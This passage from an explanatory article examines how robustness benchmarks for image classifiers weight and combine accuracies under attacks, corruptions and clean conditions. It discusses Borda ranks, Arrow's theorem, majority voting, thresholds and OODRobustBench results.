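Even a genuine positive correlation does not measure how accurate the designs are. If l_1 accuracy ranged from 0% to 3% and rose in step with clean accuracy, the correlation would be 1, but every design would be vulnerable. Convolutional networks have the lowest correlation of the three architecture types, yet the best design on each of the six datasets is convolutional.

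### How much each type counts

Weighting the five accuracies on each dataset equally gives attacks the most influence, because three of the five are measured under attack, one on clean images and one on corrupted images. The mean is therefore the accuracy a user should expect if 60% of images carry an attack, 20% carry a corruption and 20% are unaltered, a mix that few applications face.

Splitting or merging types changes the weights. The study's appendix lists 12 corruptions. If each had its own vote, corruptions would hold 12 of 16 votes. This is what happens to A and B, assuming that each corruption has the same accuracy as the average:

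| Weighting | Attacks | Corruptions | Clean | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal types | 60% | 20% | 20% | 59.0% | 57.2% |
| Three equal groups | 33% | 33% | 33% | 65.0% | 68.2% |
| 12 separate corruptions | 19% | 75% | 6% | 63.1% | 68.8% |

A leads only under the study's weighting. All three weightings are easy to defend as equal, but each gives equal weight to a different unit.

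Clean accuracy also affects the ranking more than its single term in the sum suggests, because robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack. A model with 90% clean accuracy and a 60% survival rate under each attack has 54% robust accuracy in each norm. If clean accuracy falls to 80% at the same survival rate, robust accuracy falls to 48%. The sum for that dataset loses 10 points directly and another 18 through the three attacks. Corruption accuracy would usually fall as well.

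This is not an error, since every wrong answer harms users. But a reader who assumes that lost clean accuracy affects the ranking only through the clean vote will underestimate its effect.

In a sum, a type's influence also depends on how much the models' accuracies on it differ. If every model has between 88% and 92% clean accuracy while l_1 accuracy ranges from 0% to 60%, l_1 largely decides the order. The attack budget affects this spread. The l_1 accuracies of the l_inf-trained ImageNet networks discussed earlier spanned about 29 points at a budget of 75, but only 3 points in a separate comparison at 255. Raising the budget could therefore cut the influence of l_1 on a sum to roughly a tenth. A Borda score would still give l_1 full weight, although a few images might then decide the models' order on l_1.

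### Averages or ranks

The usual argument for ranks is that scores on different scales should not be added. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, make it for benchmarks of language processing, where one metric may run from 0 to 1 and another may have no upper limit. Their example has three systems and six tasks, and lower scores are better:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Sum of scores | Sum of ranks |
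|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 16.72 | 13 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 13 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 19.61 | 12 |
| C | 0.0 | 3 | 15 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 20.23 | 11 |

System A is best by the sum of scores, and C is best by the sum of ranks. Task 3 causes the difference because its scores are the largest. Without Task 3, the sums of scores are 6.72, 6.61 and 5.23, and C is best by both methods.

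A robustness benchmark that uses only accuracies avoids the crude form of this problem, since they all run from 0% to 100%, but the models' accuracies are still spread more widely on some types than on others. A tester could rescale each type so that the accuracies have the same standard deviation, but the rescaling would depend on which models are in the pool. Adding a model could then reverse the order of two others, as with a Borda count.

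Colombo and colleagues regard the Kemeny consensus, the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters, as the ideal way to combine ranks. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so they use Borda as a fast approximation. Borda misses the Kemeny consensus for models A, B and C, because its order B, A, C has five disagreements with the five voters, while A, B, C has four.

On real leaderboards, combining ranks and averaging scores often give similar results. For three language benchmarks, Colombo and colleagues found Kendall correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 between the two rankings. Both methods ranked the same system first each time, but on one benchmark the third-best system by mean was sixth by Borda. The two methods also give similar rankings for the long fine-tuning results in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, but its short fine-tuning results show that this agreement can fail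 when many models score close to zero.

### Arrow's theorem

Model C's effect on A and B is an instance of a general problem. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem with tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three of each, no benchmark that uses only ranks can meet all of these conditions:

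- No dictator. No single task decides the order of every pair of models, whatever the other tasks say.
- Pareto efficiency. If every task ranks A above B, the benchmark does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. The order of A and B depends only on how each task orders those two.
- Universality. The method produces a ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.

Borda violates independence. Another rank-based method might avoid that, but it would have to give up one of the other conditions.

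Zhang and Hardt construct a case with nine tasks in which two of three models tie at ten wins each. Adding a fourth model breaks the tie, 19 wins to 16 (the paper misprints 16 as 17, which does not affect the order), even though the original three models keep the same order on each task.

The theorem does not apply to the sum, because the sum uses the accuracies themselves. In the example, A's sum of 2.95 and B's sum of 2.86 stay the same whether or not C is included. The sum's weakness is that it is sensitive to scale and spread.

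Zhang and Hardt tested how much this matters in practice on 11 benchmarks that rank models by win rate, which gives the same order as Borda. They ranked the top fifth of the models alone, then searched for the additions from the other four fifths that changed this order most. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved by half the length of the list or more. Ordinary growth of a leaderboard should usually cause smaller changes, because these additions were chosen to be harmful.

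They also tested seven benchmarks that average scores. They simulated replacing some of a task's correct labels with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models on that task but keeps their order. Even when every task had to keep at least a tenth of its original labels, at least one model moved by 18% to 71% of the ranking's length, depending on the benchmark. Changing an attack budget can similarly shrink the differences between models in a robustness benchmark.

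In both groups, the more the tasks disagreed about the models, the less stable the overall ranking was. *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, measures both disagreement and stability. A benchmark that repeats one attack norm under several names would produce a very stable ranking but measure very little.

### When a majority vote works

Arrow's theorem applies to methods that must handle every possible set of rankings, but real benchmarks produce only some of them. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) look for patterns that make a simple majority vote reliable. Under this rule, model A ranks above model B if more voters prefer A to B than B to A, so a third model can't affect the comparison.

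The danger is a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Gordienko and colleagues searched for cycles in a benchmark that tests language models on exam questions in 57 subjects, using measures of accuracy and efficiency as voters, and found them in 51 subjects. They also found that when they used Borda on the same data, adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 subjects. In world history, for instance, adding the least accurate model moved another from third place to fifth.

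Single-peaked rankings prevent cycles. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a top choice and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. The example fits this pattern with the order A, B, C. A ranks first under attacks, followed by B and then C. On clean and corrupted images, B ranks first, above both its neighbours. The majority ranks A above B by 3 to 2, A above C by 3 to 2 and B above C by 5 to 0, so adding C does not change the order of A and B.

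The guarantee holds only with an odd number of voters. The five types on one dataset meet this condition, but pooling all six datasets gives 30 voters. Gordienko and colleagues therefore rank the models on each dataset and then combine those rankings.

For data without a helpful pattern, they suggest the following steps:

1. Check whether the majority votes happen to form a complete ranking anyway.
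2. If not, look for a model that beats every other model.
3. If there is none, report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it.

Of 80 datasets from the machine-learning repository OpenML, 40 gave a complete ranking and another 21 had an overall winner. All but one of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set.

Majority voting makes the weighting problem worse in a robustness benchmark. A model that is more accurate than another under all three attack norms ranks above it, whatever their accuracies on clean and corrupted images. Model A would stay ahead of B even if its clean accuracy fell to 65%, as long as it remained more accurate than B under attack.

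### Separate results and minimum standards

RobustBench avoids these problems by keeping separate leaderboards for attacks and corruptions. Croce and colleagues treat performance under distribution shift as a further property to analyse, alongside fairness, privacy leakage and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) also measures robustness to attacks and to natural shifts separately. It uses PGD for the attacks and familiar objects in new settings or styles, such as sketches, for the natural shifts.

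Separate adversarial and corruption rankings leave users to decide how much weight to give each, and users may look at only one. The top model on a corruption leaderboard can have almost no robustness to adversarial attacks, and a user who checks only that leaderboard would not find out.

A full profile lists every accuracy for every model. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* publishes its individual measurements online, so readers can apply their own weights and see differences that are hidden in the sum. On Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, and on land-use images, the best designs exceed 80% accuracy on all five types, compared with the winner's overall mean of 66%.

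We can eliminate some models from a profile without weighting the scores. B is better than C on every type, so we can eliminate C. A and B remain because each is better than the other on at least one type. But with 80 designs and 30 accuracies each, many designs are likely to have some small advantage, so this step may leave a long list.

To choose between the rest, users can weight each score by how often they expect its condition to occur. Suppose 70% of unattacked images are clean and 30% are corrupted. B's accuracy on these images is then 9.7 points higher than A's. If attackers use the three norms equally often, A's accuracy under attack is 9.3 points higher than B's. A is the better choice only if more than 9.7 / (9.7 + 9.3), or about 51%, of all images are attacked.

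This calculation works well for corruptions because their frequency does not depend on the model. But attackers may switch to whichever norm works best, and a user who expects this should enter union accuracy for attacks instead of an average over norms.

Setting a minimum score for each type of test prevents a high score on one from making up for failure on another. If a user required 85% on clean images, 70% on corruptions and 40% under l_inf attack, only B would qualify. If the only requirement were at least 35% under every attack norm, only A would qualify. Choosing thresholds takes as much judgement as choosing weights, but thresholds are easier to relate to a practical requirement, such as the highest error rate an operator can tolerate.

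Thresholds also magnify sampling error. With 1,000 test images, B's 42% under l_inf attack is compatible with a true accuracy just below 40%. A careful standard would apply the threshold to the lower end of the confidence interval and set it well above chance, so that a classifier that always gives the same answer can't pass.

### Attacks on corrupted images

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures what happens when an attacker targets an image that is already foggy or noisy, which none of the methods above do. It applies the 15 usual corruptions at five severities to the test images, adds four collections of images from other sources, and attacks the resulting images. A separate part of the benchmark attacks ordinary test images in six ways that most of the models were not trained on, including larger budgets, a different norm and changes of colour.

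They evaluated 706 models. AutoAttack would have taken too long for 80 attacked test sets per model, so they used a method about 32 times faster that gives similar results. These are four of the CIFAR-10 models trained against l_inf attacks:

| Model | Ordinary images | Shifted images | Unfamiliar attacks | Mean of the last two | Rank on ordinary images | Rank by that mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
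| Wang | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 40.1% | 1 | 2 |
| Bai | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 45.0% | 2 | 1 |
| Rade | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 32.6% | 22 | 57 |
| Pang | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 39.3% | 70 | 3 |

Across the models in this category, robust accuracy was on average 18 points lower on shifted images, meaning corrupted images and those from other sources, than on ordinary ones. Fog lowered robust accuracy by 30 points, and contrast corruption lowered it by 32.

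Rade's model fell from 22nd to 57th place largely because of noise. Gaussian noise lowered its robust accuracy by 46 points, compared with 9 for the average model. Separate tests of attacks and noise could miss this weakness because it appears when the two are combined.

Pang's model rose from 70th to third place for a different reason. Its robust accuracy on shifted images is lower than Rade's, and its high rank comes from its score on the unfamiliar attacks, which makes up half of the final score. If that score had less weight, the model would lose most of its gain.

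Li and colleagues also had to choose weights within the shifted images. The four other image collections together count as much as all 75 corrupted test sets, so one collection has about 19 times the weight of one corruption at one severity.

The benchmark also shows how misleading a corruption ranking alone can be. CARD-Deck, which then led RobustBench's corruption ranking, had 96.5% accuracy on ordinary images and 83.5% on shifted ones. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 1.0% on ordinary images and 0.5% on shifted ones.

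For adversarially trained models, robust accuracy on ordinary images often predicts the result of the combined test. Li and colleagues found that it explained more than 90% of the variation in robust accuracy on shifted images for most kinds of shift. Croce and colleagues had seen such a trend earlier in 39 models and three shifts, which Li and colleagues consider too narrow a basis for prediction. Noise, fog and contrast fit the trend less well in the larger study, so attacks on images with those corruptions add the most information.

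If this trend continued until a model reached 100% robust accuracy on ordinary images, its robust accuracy on shifted images would be only about 66% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. These estimates are rough because such a model would be far outside the range of the data, but they suggest that progress on the usual leaderboards will not by itself solve the combined problem.

Li and colleagues adapt the effective robustness measure from Taori and colleagues to find methods that do better than the trend. They subtract the robust accuracy that the trend predicts for shifted images from the robust accuracy a model reaches on them. This removes the advantage of being more robust on ordinary images, but a model with a high value can still be a poor choice. A model with 30% robust accuracy where the trend predicts 25% has a higher effective robustness than one with 44% where the trend predicts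 43%, yet it fails on many more images.
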